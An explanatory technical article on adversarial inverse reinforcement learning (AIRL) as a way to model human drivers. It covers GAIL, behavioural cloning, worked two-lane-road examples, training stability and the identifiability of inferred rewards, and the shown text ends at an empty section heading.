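# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning for modelling human drivers

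## What does it mean to infer a driver's reward from recorded driving?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that learns a policy and a reward function from recordings of someone performing a task. The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reward function gives a number to each situation, or to each situation and action, which the person is assumed to be maximising over time. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and tried it on small artificial problems and simulated control tasks. Other researchers have since applied it to human drivers, often on motorways.

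Driver models matter mainly for simulation, because developers test automated vehicles in simulated traffic and need a way to control the other cars. According to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, popular simulators typically move those cars by simple rules or replay recorded tracks. A learned driver model can brake when the vehicle under test cuts in front of it, but a replayed car keeps to its track.

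Success here could mean either that the learned policy drives the way people drive or that the learned reward is the one the driver actually has. The first does not prove the second, because a policy can reproduce a driver's behaviour almost perfectly even when the reward behind it is wrong.

### A driver on a two-lane road

The standard way to describe a task of this kind is as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations), a set of actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics determine how the state changes after an action, which in traffic includes how the vehicle and the other road users respond. The discount factor reduces the weight of future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

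A simple example is a driver on a two-lane road who chooses, at each step, the lane for the next step. The car always ends up in the chosen lane. The reward is 1 for each step in the right lane and 0 for each step in the left lane. It depends on the lane the car is in now, so a choice first affects the reward one step later. The discount factor is 0.9.

Reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total, usually by trial and error in a simulator. This example doesn't need a simulator because the best policy is to always choose the right lane. A driver who starts in the right lane collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a driver who starts in the left lane collects 9.

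Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, meaning recorded states and actions, and infers a reward under which that behaviour is roughly optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for teaching a machine a skill and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

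One reason to infer the reward, and not just the policy that drives the car, is that a policy is tied to the conditions in which it was learned. On ice or in a loaded van, the best actions change but the driver's wishes may stay the same, and one can then use the reward to train a new policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

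Another reason to infer a reward is to explain a driver's behaviour. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) fitted separate rewards to individual motorway drivers. Each reward was a weighted sum of features with a physical meaning, so a reader can compare one driver's weights with another's. The personal rewards predicted driving better than a single reward shared by all drivers.

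Inferring a reward can also be more convenient than writing one by hand. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives driving as its example of a task in which it is hard to specify how the different aims should trade off.

How closely the inferred reward must match the driver's own depends on which of these reasons applies. If the aim is only to avoid writing the reward by hand, any reward that trains a good driver is enough. Explaining a driver, or predicting how the same driver would behave on ice, requires a much closer match.

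### Allowing for drivers who vary

The assumption of optimal behaviour fails if it is taken literally. Suppose the recordings show a driver who mostly chooses the right lane but sometimes the left. If every choice was optimal, the inferred reward must be equal in both lanes, even though the driver clearly prefers the right.

Maximum entropy IRL solves this by making better actions more likely without making them certain. In the original version, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Many probability distributions over paths would match the recorded driving on average. Ziebart and colleagues justify this formula by choosing the distribution with the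 highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond what the data require.

They tested it on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. The fitted model also gave penalties, in seconds, for turns and types of road. But the test measured only how well the model predicted routes, so it gives no independent evidence that the drivers themselves weighed turns and roads this way.

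The 2008 formula suits dynamics without chance, such as a road map, but traffic is full of chance, at least from one driver's viewpoint. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) show that if the formula is simply multiplied by the probabilities of events, a path with a high enough reward can get a high probability even if it depends on luck, as though the driver could also choose how chance events turn out. A driver modelled this way would pull out into gaps that usually close. The later "causal" version, on which AIRL builds, avoids this by letting each choice depend only on what the driver knows at that moment.

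In the causal version the driver maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (the entropy of the policy at each step). Gleave and Toyer describe the bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The solution takes three lines:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

Here *s'* is the state that follows action *a*, V(s) is the driver's expected future reward from state *s*, including the bonus, and Q(s,a) is the expected future reward if the driver takes action *a* first. If the dynamics are random, an average over the possible next states replaces V(s'). The difference Q − V is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, with the bonus included in the average. The probability of an action is the exponential of its advantage.

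For the two-lane road this works out by hand. Whichever lane the car is in, the driver faces the same two options with the same two futures. The only difference between being on the right and being on the left is therefore the reward for the current step, so V(right) − V(left) = 1. Choosing the right lane gets the driver that difference one step later, discounted, so its Q is higher by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The odds of choosing right over left are then e^0.9, about 2.46 to 1, and

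$$\pi(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{0.9}}{1 + e^{0.9}} \approx 0.711$$

from either lane. The prospects themselves are V(right) ≈ 13.41 and V(left) ≈ 12.41. Of the 13.41, about 7.40 is reward and 6.01 is randomness bonus. The driver gives up some of the 10 units available for staying right and gets the rest back in variety.

Inferring the reward reverses this calculation. We have recordings in which 71.1% of choices go to the right lane, and we want to find the reward θ for a step in that lane, with the left lane's reward set to 0 and the discount factor known. We start with θ = 0, where the model chooses each lane half the time. That is too little time on the right, so we raise θ. At θ = 0.5 the model chooses right 61% of the time, which is still too little. At θ = 1 the frequencies match and we stop. Maximum entropy IRL does the same on real problems with many features. It adjusts the weights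 until the model produces as much of each feature as the recordings contain. This takes a lot of computation because we have to solve for the policy again after every adjustment.

The driver chooses the right lane 86% of the time at θ = 2 and almost 99% of the time at θ = 5. A large reward can therefore reflect either a strong preference or consistent choices, and the model can't distinguish a careless driver with a strong preference from a careful driver with a weak one. Rewards of a different shape would also fit the same 71.1%, a problem with a large literature of its own.

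### Copying the actions directly

A much simpler way to get a policy is to skip the reward. Behavioural cloning (BC) uses ordinary supervised learning on the recordings to fit a model that predicts the driver's action from the situation. On the two-lane road, it would count the choices from each lane and get 71.1%, which is exactly right for that road.

On a real road, the clone's own errors affect the situations it meets next. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe et al., 2020) describes this problem, known as covariate shift. The clone is trained only on states that human drivers reached. When it drives, each small error moves the car slightly away from those states, for example towards the edge of the lane. The recordings hold few examples of how to recover from there, so the next prediction is worse and takes the car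 further out.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on how much worse an imitator can perform than the demonstrator. The bound grows with the square of the task's length, because a mistake at one step can spoil every step after it. With T steps and a small chance ε of a mistake at each, the total damage can reach roughly εT²/2, so doubling the length of a drive can quadruple the damage.

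More recent theory reaches different results for discrete and continuous actions. Foster, Block and Misra re-examined the quadratic dependence in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. As *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarises their result, changing only the training loss can remove the penalty for long tasks when the actions are discrete, as in the choice between two lanes. Steering and acceleration are continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system being controlled is stable. It also finds that demonstrations with good coverage of the possible states avoid the problem. Motorway recordings fall far short of such coverage, since they contain thousands of cars driving normally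 and hardly any recovering from the verge.

### GAIL and the first adversarial drivers

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, addresses covariate shift by training the policy in a simulator. A second model, the discriminator, takes single pairs of situation and action and estimates the probability D that each came from the recordings. The policy's training signal is −log(1 − D), which increases with D. Training alternates between the two models. The policy also receives this signal in the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it can learn to recover from them.

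The simulated driver on the two-lane road starts by tossing a coin at each step to choose its lane. Staying in the right lane accounts for about 51% of the recorded steps but only 25% of the simulated ones, so the best possible discriminator gives D = 0.51/(0.51 + 0.25) ≈ 0.67 and a signal of about 1.11. Staying in the left lane accounts for 8% of the recorded steps and 25% of the simulated ones, so D ≈ 0.25 and the signal is 0.29. The policy therefore shifts towards the right lane. When it chooses that lane 71.1% of the time, the recorded and simulated steps are indistinguishable, D is 0.5 everywhere, and the signal is 0.69 in both lanes.

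So once GAIL has copied the driver perfectly, its training signal contains no information about the preference for the right lane. Fu and colleagues make the general point that a fully trained GAIL discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. AIRL also trains a policy against a discriminator, but it gives the discriminator a special form that lets us extract a reward from it.

In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Kuefler, Morton and colleagues were the first to train models of motorway drivers this way. Their policy received 51 numbers at each step: eight about the car and its lane, 40 from twenty simulated range-finding beams, and three flags for collision, leaving the road and reversing. It returned an acceleration and a turn rate. They trained networks with and without memory, using both BC and GAIL, and ran each network twenty times in each of 1,000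 ten-second scenes.

BC was more accurate for about the first two seconds, but then its errors accumulated and GAIL became more accurate. Apart from a hand-written rule-based controller, only the GAIL drivers stayed on the road for long stretches. The GAIL network with memory also came closest to the human rates of lane changes, collisions and time off the road, though it rarely braked hard. On straight road, it also alternated between small left and right turns where a person would hold the wheel still.

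The collision figures deserve some caution because the surrounding cars replayed their recorded tracks, with emergency braking added, and could not fully respond to a car that drove differently from the original one. Even the rule-based controller, which should not crash at all, collided about as often as the GAIL driver with memory.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that when a policy trained on a single car controlled many cars at once, its position errors rose rapidly with the number of cars. Each learned driver behaves slightly differently from a human, which puts its neighbours in unfamiliar situations and brings back covariate shift. The researchers' method, PS-GAIL, instead trains one shared policy on many cars together, adding ten at a time until there are 100. Errors then grew much more slowly. The method relies on assumptions that they call idealisations, including that all drivers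 have the same reward and that no driver's reward depends on what the others do.

In a variant named RAIL, they also added penalties by hand, with a full penalty for a collision or for leaving the road and half that for braking harder than 3 m/s². The resulting drivers crashed less, braked hard less often and followed the recorded positions more closely. The penalties improve the policy but make the method worse at learning what drivers want, because the designers, as they acknowledge, now choose the ratio between the penalties for a crash and a hard stop.

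A third experiment used artificial drivers with four known styles, from passive to aggressive, on an oval track. With plain GAIL, the imitated styles stayed distinct for about ten seconds and then drifted towards an average driver. A reward inferred from pooled recordings may likewise describe an average of people with different preferences.

### What the recordings contain

The early studies used NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a public dataset from the US Federal Highway Administration, whose contractors filmed traffic from tall buildings and tracked every vehicle in the footage. Kuefler and colleagues used two of its sites, each with 45 minutes of driving at ten frames a second. One is about 640 metres of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles, with five main lanes and a sixth for entering and leaving. The other is about 500 metres of Interstate 80 near San Francisco. Traffic ranges from free-flowing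 to fully congested, with a lot of merging, which makes the data useful for studying how drivers interact.

Later datasets rely largely on drones. highD contains drone footage of German motorways at 25 frames a second. INTERACTION uses both drones and fixed cameras to cover roundabouts, junctions and merges in several countries, and includes lane maps. The DeepScenario drone recordings provide three-dimensional tracks of pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles.

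These cameras record only positions, so researchers have to work out afterwards the driver's actions, such as acceleration and steering. At ten frames a second, an error of 10 centimetres in a single frame creates a false acceleration of up to 20 m/s², roughly twice the deceleration of an emergency stop on a dry road. Kuefler and colleagues therefore smoothed the tracks with a filter based on a simple model of how a car moves. The actions a method learns from partly depend on that filter.

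The data also cover only a short part of each trip. At 100 km/h a car crosses 640 metres in 23 seconds, which is too brief to show where the driver is going. Huang and colleagues point out that the recorded state is only a partial observation, and that drivers also act on navigational goals and intentions that no sensor on the road picks up. The data don't show attention either, since a track recorded from above looks the same whether the driver saw the car alongside or was reading a message.

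These gaps affect the inferred reward more than the policy. On the two-lane road, another driver might strongly prefer the right lane but have a good reason to choose the left at 29% of steps, such as an upcoming exit or debris ahead. If only the lane is recorded, this driver's lane frequencies look the same as those of the driver in the example, who mildly prefers the right lane and chooses with some randomness. A policy that chooses the right lane 71.1% of the time matches both drivers on average, but the inferred reward of 1 per step is correct only for the driver in the example.

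## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning work?

Unlike GAIL's discriminator, AIRL's includes the policy's action probabilities in its formula, so the learned part describes the recorded driver. Under the right conditions, a reward can be recovered from that part.

### From whole drives to single steps

Maximum entropy IRL turns the exponential of a path's total reward into a probability by dividing it by the sum of these exponentials over all possible paths. That sum is infeasible to compute exactly for a car with continuous steering and speed. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it from samples. Their method draws paths from a policy and weights each one by the exponential of its reward, divided by its probability under the policy. It keeps improving the policy on the current reward, so that the samples come from the regions that contribute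 most to the sum. This avoids solving for the best policy after every change to the reward, and it doesn't require a model of the dynamics. They used the method to teach a real robot to place a dish in a rack.

Later that year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to a special kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. The best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is the probability of a sample in the real data and q is its probability under the generator. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole fraction. If the generator is a policy, however, we can calculate q and only need to learn p:

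$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{f(\tau)}}{e^{f(\tau)} + \pi(\tau)}$$

Here τ is a whole trajectory, π(τ) is its probability under the policy and f(τ) is a learned score. The best f is the logarithm of p, whatever the current policy is. Finn and her co-authors hoped this independence would make training more stable.

Their paper was theoretical, and when Fu and colleagues implemented the method, under the name GAN-GCL, it learned very poorly. They attributed this to the high variance of estimates based on whole trajectories. The two-lane road shows where the variance comes from. Suppose the learner tosses a coin for its lane at each step, while the recorded driver chooses the right lane 71.1% of the time. A choice of right is then 0.711/0.5 ≈ 1.42 times as likely for the recorded driver as for the learner, and a choice of left is 0.58 times as likely. Over 100 steps these ratios multiply. A simulated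 drive with 50 choices of right gets a ratio of about 0.00006, and one with 71 gets about 9,000. An average of these ratios therefore depends almost entirely on the few drives with the largest ones.

AIRL therefore scores one step at a time, where the ratio in this example is never more extreme than 0.58 or 1.42.

### The training loop

The single-step discriminator has the same form as before:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

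D is above one half wherever e^f is larger than the policy's probability for the action. Training starts with an arbitrary policy and an untrained f, and then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store the situations and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to separate the recorded steps from the simulated ones. Only f changes here, because π(a|s) comes directly from the current policy.
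3. Compute the surrogate reward, log D − log(1 − D), for each simulated step.
4. Update the policy with a reinforcement learning method to increase its expected total surrogate reward.

In the second step, Fu and colleagues also mixed simulated steps from the previous 20 rounds into the discriminator's training data, because a reward trained only against the latest policy can lose what it learned from earlier ones. It then explains behaviour only near the latest policy, and a new policy trained on it from scratch may fail.

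### The surrogate reward

The surrogate reward simplifies neatly. Since 1 − D = π/(e^f + π), the denominators cancel when we divide D by 1 − D:

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = \log \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{\pi(a \mid s)} = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The term −log π(a|s) is large for actions that the policy rarely takes, and its average over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy. A policy that maximises the surrogate reward therefore maximises f plus an entropy bonus. This is the entropy-regularised problem that the driver solves in the maximum causal entropy model, with f in place of the reward. GAIL's signal, −log(1 − D), doesn't simplify this way.

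The bonus need not mean that drivers enjoy variety. Economists have long modelled repeated decisions with "dynamic discrete choice", in which a person has no taste for randomness but a private, random influence shifts the appeal of each option at each step. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that this model and the one with the bonus give identical choice probabilities if the influences follow a particular distribution, so researchers can't distinguish the two from recorded behaviour.

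As an example of the signal, suppose f is already correct for the driver on the two-lane road, but the learner still chooses left or right with equal probability. Then, from either lane, f is log 0.711 ≈ −0.34 for choosing right and log 0.289 ≈ −1.24 for choosing left (the next subsection shows why these values are correct). The learner's log π is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for both choices.

| Choice | e^f | π | D | Surrogate reward |
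|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.711 | 0.5 | 0.587 | +0.35 |
| Left | 0.289 | 0.5 | 0.366 | −0.55 |

As the policy shifts towards the right lane, −log π falls for choosing right and rises for choosing left, until both surrogate rewards reach zero at 71.1%.

When the discriminator is optimal, AIRL's surrogate reward is the logarithm of the ratio between how common a step is in the recordings and how common it is in the simulation. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare this with GAIL, whose signal is the logarithm of one plus the ratio. AIRL's signal penalises steps that the learner takes too often and rewards those it takes too rarely, whereas GAIL's is never negative. They also used a language model to search for better ways to turn the ratio into a training signal, and found one that outperformed both methods on simulated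 control tasks and small video games. However, they aimed only to improve policies, and a rule chosen for that purpose may leave no reward to extract.

The logarithm also affects what happens when a policy is too simple to reproduce all the recorded behaviour. Suppose some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. A simple policy fitted by behavioural cloning may average the two and steer at the obstacle. AIRL's objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) explains that this objective discourages behaviour absent from the recordings, even if the policy then reproduces less of their variety. A driver model learned with AIRL would therefore tend to pass the obstacle on one side only.

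### What f is when training succeeds

If the learned policy comes to match the driver's, every step is equally common in the recordings and in the simulation. The best discriminator can then do no better than D = 1/2 everywhere. By the formula for D, this requires e^f = π, and π is now the driver's own policy, π_E. In the maximum causal entropy model, the probability of an action is the exponential of its advantage, so

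$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The policy is also stable at this point. When f = log π_E, the values of e^f add up to 1 in every state, so the expected future total, including the randomness bonus, is zero everywhere. The best policy for f is then e^f, which is π_E.

At this point the surrogate reward is zero for every step, which is as uninformative as GAIL's constant 0.69. But f still contains the driver's preference. On the two-lane road, f is 0.90 higher for choosing right than for choosing left.

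However, f is the advantage, not the reward. The driver's reward is 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left, whichever lane the driver chooses next, whereas f depends only on that choice. The gap of 0.90 between the two choices is a discounted reward from one step later, so it combines what the driver wants with where each action leads. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the dynamics. If a fault swapped the controls, so that choosing right took the car left, f would still be higher for choosing right, and a policy trained on it would end up mostly in the left lane.

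### Splitting f into a reward and a value

To separate the two, Fu and colleagues build f from two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function g is meant to recover the reward, and h is meant to recover V, the driver's expected future reward from each state. The h terms shape the reward by adding the discounted "potential" of the next state and subtracting that of the current one. This kind of reward shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so h can absorb the part of the advantage that comes from the dynamics. If the dynamics are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state, the true advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which has the same form as g plus the h terms.

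On the two-lane road, the correct values are g = 1 and h = 13.41 for the right lane, and g = 0 and h = 12.41 for the left:

| Current lane | Next lane | g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 13.41 | −0.34 |
| Right | Left | 1 + 0.9 × 12.41 − 13.41 | −1.24 |
| Left | Right | 0 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 | −0.34 |
| Left | Left | 0 + 0.9 × 12.41 − 12.41 | −1.24 |

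The four values of f are the same as before, but g now shows directly that the driver prefers the right lane. After training, one keeps g as the learned reward and can discard h.

The discriminator uses only the sum, f, so its accuracy doesn't show whether f is split correctly between g and h. For example, adding 10 to both values of h and 1 to both values of g leaves f unchanged. This change is harmless because adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect which policy is best. The problem is worse if g can also depend on the action, because g can then equal the whole advantage, with h at zero, leaving the reward as entangled as before.

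Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward up to a constant under conditions that include a state-only reward and deterministic dynamics. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the split as approximate when either of these two conditions fails. Random dynamics cause trouble because, of the possible next states, f uses only the one that occurred. Gleave and Toyer point out that two actions with different advantages can lead to the same next state, so no function of the two states can equal the advantage in that case. In traffic, for example, a driver who eases off and one who doesn't may end up with the same gap to the car in front, depending on what that car does.

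### The 2017 imitation benchmarks

Fu and colleagues first tested how well AIRL imitates a demonstrator in an unchanged environment. The four standard simulated tasks were swinging up a pendulum and moving three jointed bodies called Ant, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah. For each task, they trained a demonstrator on the true reward, collected 50 demonstrations, and trained the imitators without access to that reward. Each score is the total true reward, averaged over five runs.

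| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL (whole trajectories) | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL and GAIL perform about equally well. GAIL is ahead on Ant and AIRL on Half-Cheetah, but neither gap is strong evidence of a real difference, because the table covers only five runs and gives no measure of spread. Fu and colleagues took the result as evidence against the belief that inferring a reward makes imitation less efficient. The switch to single steps also mattered, since GAN-GCL came close to the other methods only on the pendulum.

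The AIRL row uses an unrestricted f, which can depend on the action in any way. The state-only version offers a more trustworthy reward, which one might hope to read from its g, but it imitates less well. It did slightly worse on three tasks and scored less than half as much on Half-Cheetah.

The benchmarks are weak evidence of how well the method models human drivers. The demonstrators were artificial policies trained to maximise a known reward, which is close to what the method assumes, and the imitators did not have to respond to other road users. Fu and colleagues compare this evaluation to testing on the training set.

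### Does training reach the optimum?

Interpreting f as an advantage and g as a reward is valid only when the learned policy matches the driver's. There is no general proof that training achieves this match.

Fu and colleagues justified AIRL by arguing that each discriminator update changes f the way maximum entropy IRL would change the reward, provided the policy is already optimal for the current f. Later authors found that this argument needs further conditions. Gleave and Toyer's version of the proof assumes that f is already the advantage for some reward, and they note that nothing guarantees this at any stage of training. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) makes the same assumption in its proof for stochastic dynamics. According to Arenz and Neumann, the two kinds of update are the same only once the policy reproduces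 the recordings perfectly. We can therefore use the connection to maximum entropy IRL to interpret a finished result, but not to show that training will reach one.

Arenz and Neumann also work out what f contains in the meantime. If the discriminator is as good as possible for the current policy, then

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \log \frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

where q(s) is how often the recorded driver is in state s and p(s) is how often the learner is. The second term disappears only when the two visit every state equally often. Against the coin-tossing learner, it adds 0.35 to f in the right lane and subtracts 0.55 in the left. Staying right then scores 0.01 instead of −0.34, and D is 0.67 instead of 0.587, the same as for GAIL's discriminator. So the switch to single steps had a price. In the trajectory version the best f doesn't depend on the learner, but here it shifts whenever the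 learner's behaviour does.

This can make training swing back and forth. Suppose we train the discriminator perfectly in each round and then fully optimise the policy for the resulting f. The coin-tossing learner gets a bonus for being in the right lane on top of the driver's real preference for it, and jumps to choosing right 85% of the time. It is now in the right lane too often, so the bonus becomes a penalty and the policy drops to 54%. Next it goes to 83%, then 58%, and it takes about twenty rounds to get within roughly two percentage points of the correct 71.1%. If the policy moves only half the way each time (measured in log-odds), it reaches 70% in the first round and 71% in the second.

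Fu and colleagues updated their policies with trust region policy optimisation, which limits the size of each update. Arenz and Neumann argue that AIRL doesn't need such limits. In an ordinary adversarial method, each policy update treats the discriminator's output as fixed, although that output is valid only for policies close to the current one. In AIRL, the −log π term changes with the policy, and they know of no adversarial game that matches this. They conclude that with a perfect discriminator, any improvement on the current objective brings the policy closer to the recordings, and that training converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. The first conclusion looks too optimistic in the two-lane road example, where the policy that chooses right 54% of the time is further from the recorded driver than the 85% policy before it. However, the example counts all steps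 equally, as practical discriminators do, while their analysis gives later steps less weight.

The randomness (entropy) bonus is another possible obstacle. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when GAIL's training includes this bonus, a policy matching the expert is not an equilibrium, and training drifts away from it even if it starts there. On the two-lane road, once GAIL has matched the driver, its signal is the same for both lanes, so only the bonus still acts on the policy, pulling it back towards choosing each lane with equal probability. The proof doesn't cover AIRL, and AIRL's own objective avoids this drift because the gap of 0.90 in f exactly balances the bonus. The problem would return if the reinforcement learning method added a second entropy bonus.

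Soft actor-critic, a popular method that reuses old data efficiently, does add an entropy term. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) still recommend it for imitation. They combined it with several policy updates per discriminator update to keep the discriminator from overfitting. On four simulated tasks, with five runs each, this version learned faster than one based on a more standard method and came close to the expert's score. The drift may therefore be small in practice, at least for the policy. However, they advise against soft actor-critic for recovering a reward that transfers to new dynamics, because its entropy term distorts the learned reward.

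The "algebraic equilibrium proof" mentioned in their paper's subtitle gives a condition on the dynamics under which the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant. It starts from a reward that already produces the optimal policy, so it doesn't show that training will find one.

Researchers use various techniques to stabilise training, but their advice conflicts. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial IRL to language models, updates the discriminator several times per policy update because a single update left it undertrained. This is the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' approach, and the right balance presumably depends on whether the discriminator or the policy is lagging behind. The 2025 paper also stores old samples and caps extreme rewards. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse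 Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) attributes the instability of adversarial IRL to its two-player structure and instead updates the reward and policy jointly.

The discriminator's output is not a reliable sign that training has succeeded. Theory predicts an output near one half everywhere for a perfect match, but a discriminator too weak to detect the remaining differences produces the same output.

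## When does behaviour reveal the reward, and when can it not?

Even if the learned policy matches the driver's exactly, several rewards can produce that policy. More recordings from the same road won't separate them, because they all predict the same driving there. Some differ only by a constant, which is usually harmless, but others predict opposite behaviour once the vehicle changes.

### Constants, scale and shaping

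If we assume a driver always takes the best action, behaviour reveals very little about the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any driver. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Two quite different rewards can also make the same policy optimal.

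The maximum entropy assumption rules out constant rewards and allows the reward's scale to be inferred from behaviour. On the two-lane road, only a reward of 1 for the right lane gave the recorded 71.1%, while 0 gave 50% and 2 gave 86%. However, this fixes the scale only relative to the weight of the randomness bonus, which is set to 1 by convention. Doubling both the reward and that weight does not change the policy.

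Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal behaviour unless some drives end early. In a simulator that stops at a collision, a driver who crashes loses all later rewards, so adding a large positive constant makes crashing much worse.

Behaviour also cannot reveal reward shaping, which the h terms in AIRL represent, even under the maximum entropy assumption. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Over a long drive these additions cancel, because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the driver's choices cannot affect it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the dynamics. Fu and colleagues report that they also proved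 no other kind of change is guaranteed to do so if the dynamics are unknown.

For example, if the right lane has a potential of 10 and the left lane has a potential of 0, a driver who stays in the right lane receives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 per step. The reward is 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 for moving from right to left, 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 for moving from left to right, and 0 for staying in the left lane. With this reward the driver still chooses right 71.1% of the time, but someone who took it as a description of the driver would conclude that the driver enjoys changing to the right lane and gets nothing from being in it.

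### All the rewards that fit one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the complete set of rewards that fit a given policy under the maximum causal entropy model. With the bonus weight at 1, each of them has the form

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

where v can be any function of the state, and the average is over the states that might follow action a. Each v gives exactly one reward, and v then turns out to be the driver's expected future reward under it. So the policy and v together determine the reward, but the policy alone gives no information about v.

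With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so it leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined. On the two-lane road, there are four reward numbers and two observed probabilities, which leaves two numbers undetermined. One of them is the added constant.

The other free number decides whether the driver likes being in the right lane or likes choosing it. Normally these go together, since the car always ends up in the chosen lane. The recorded odds show that the driver's total preference for choosing right is 0.9. This total is the reward for the choice itself plus 0.9 times the reward for being in the right lane, which arrives one step later. Any split between the two fits equally well:

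| Reward for being in the right lane | Reward for choosing right | Time in right lane, normal controls | Time in right lane, reversed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 71.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 71.1% | 28.9% |
| −9 | 9 | 71.1% | almost 0% |

For the last column, we train a new policy on each reward in a car with reversed controls. The reward of 0.9 for choosing right is log π (−0.34 for right and −1.24 for left) plus a constant. Like the f discussed earlier, it therefore still reinforces choosing right, even though that now leads to the left lane. The state-only reward gives 1 for being in the right lane, so the new policy learns to choose left and stays in the right lane as often as before.

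Setting v to zero in the formula gives the reward log π. A driver with that reward has the same prospects in every state, so they never need to look ahead. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.

The bottom row is the shaped reward from the earlier example, rewritten to depend on the lane the car is in and the lane it chooses. It fails because of this change. If the reward still depended on the lane the car actually enters, the 1999 theorem would apply and the reward would still work with reversed controls. When a reward depends only on the current state and action, the next state is not an input, so any potential the reward contains has the old dynamics built in. The simplest version of AIRL has this weakness because its f depends only on the state and action.

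### What a second driver or a second car would add

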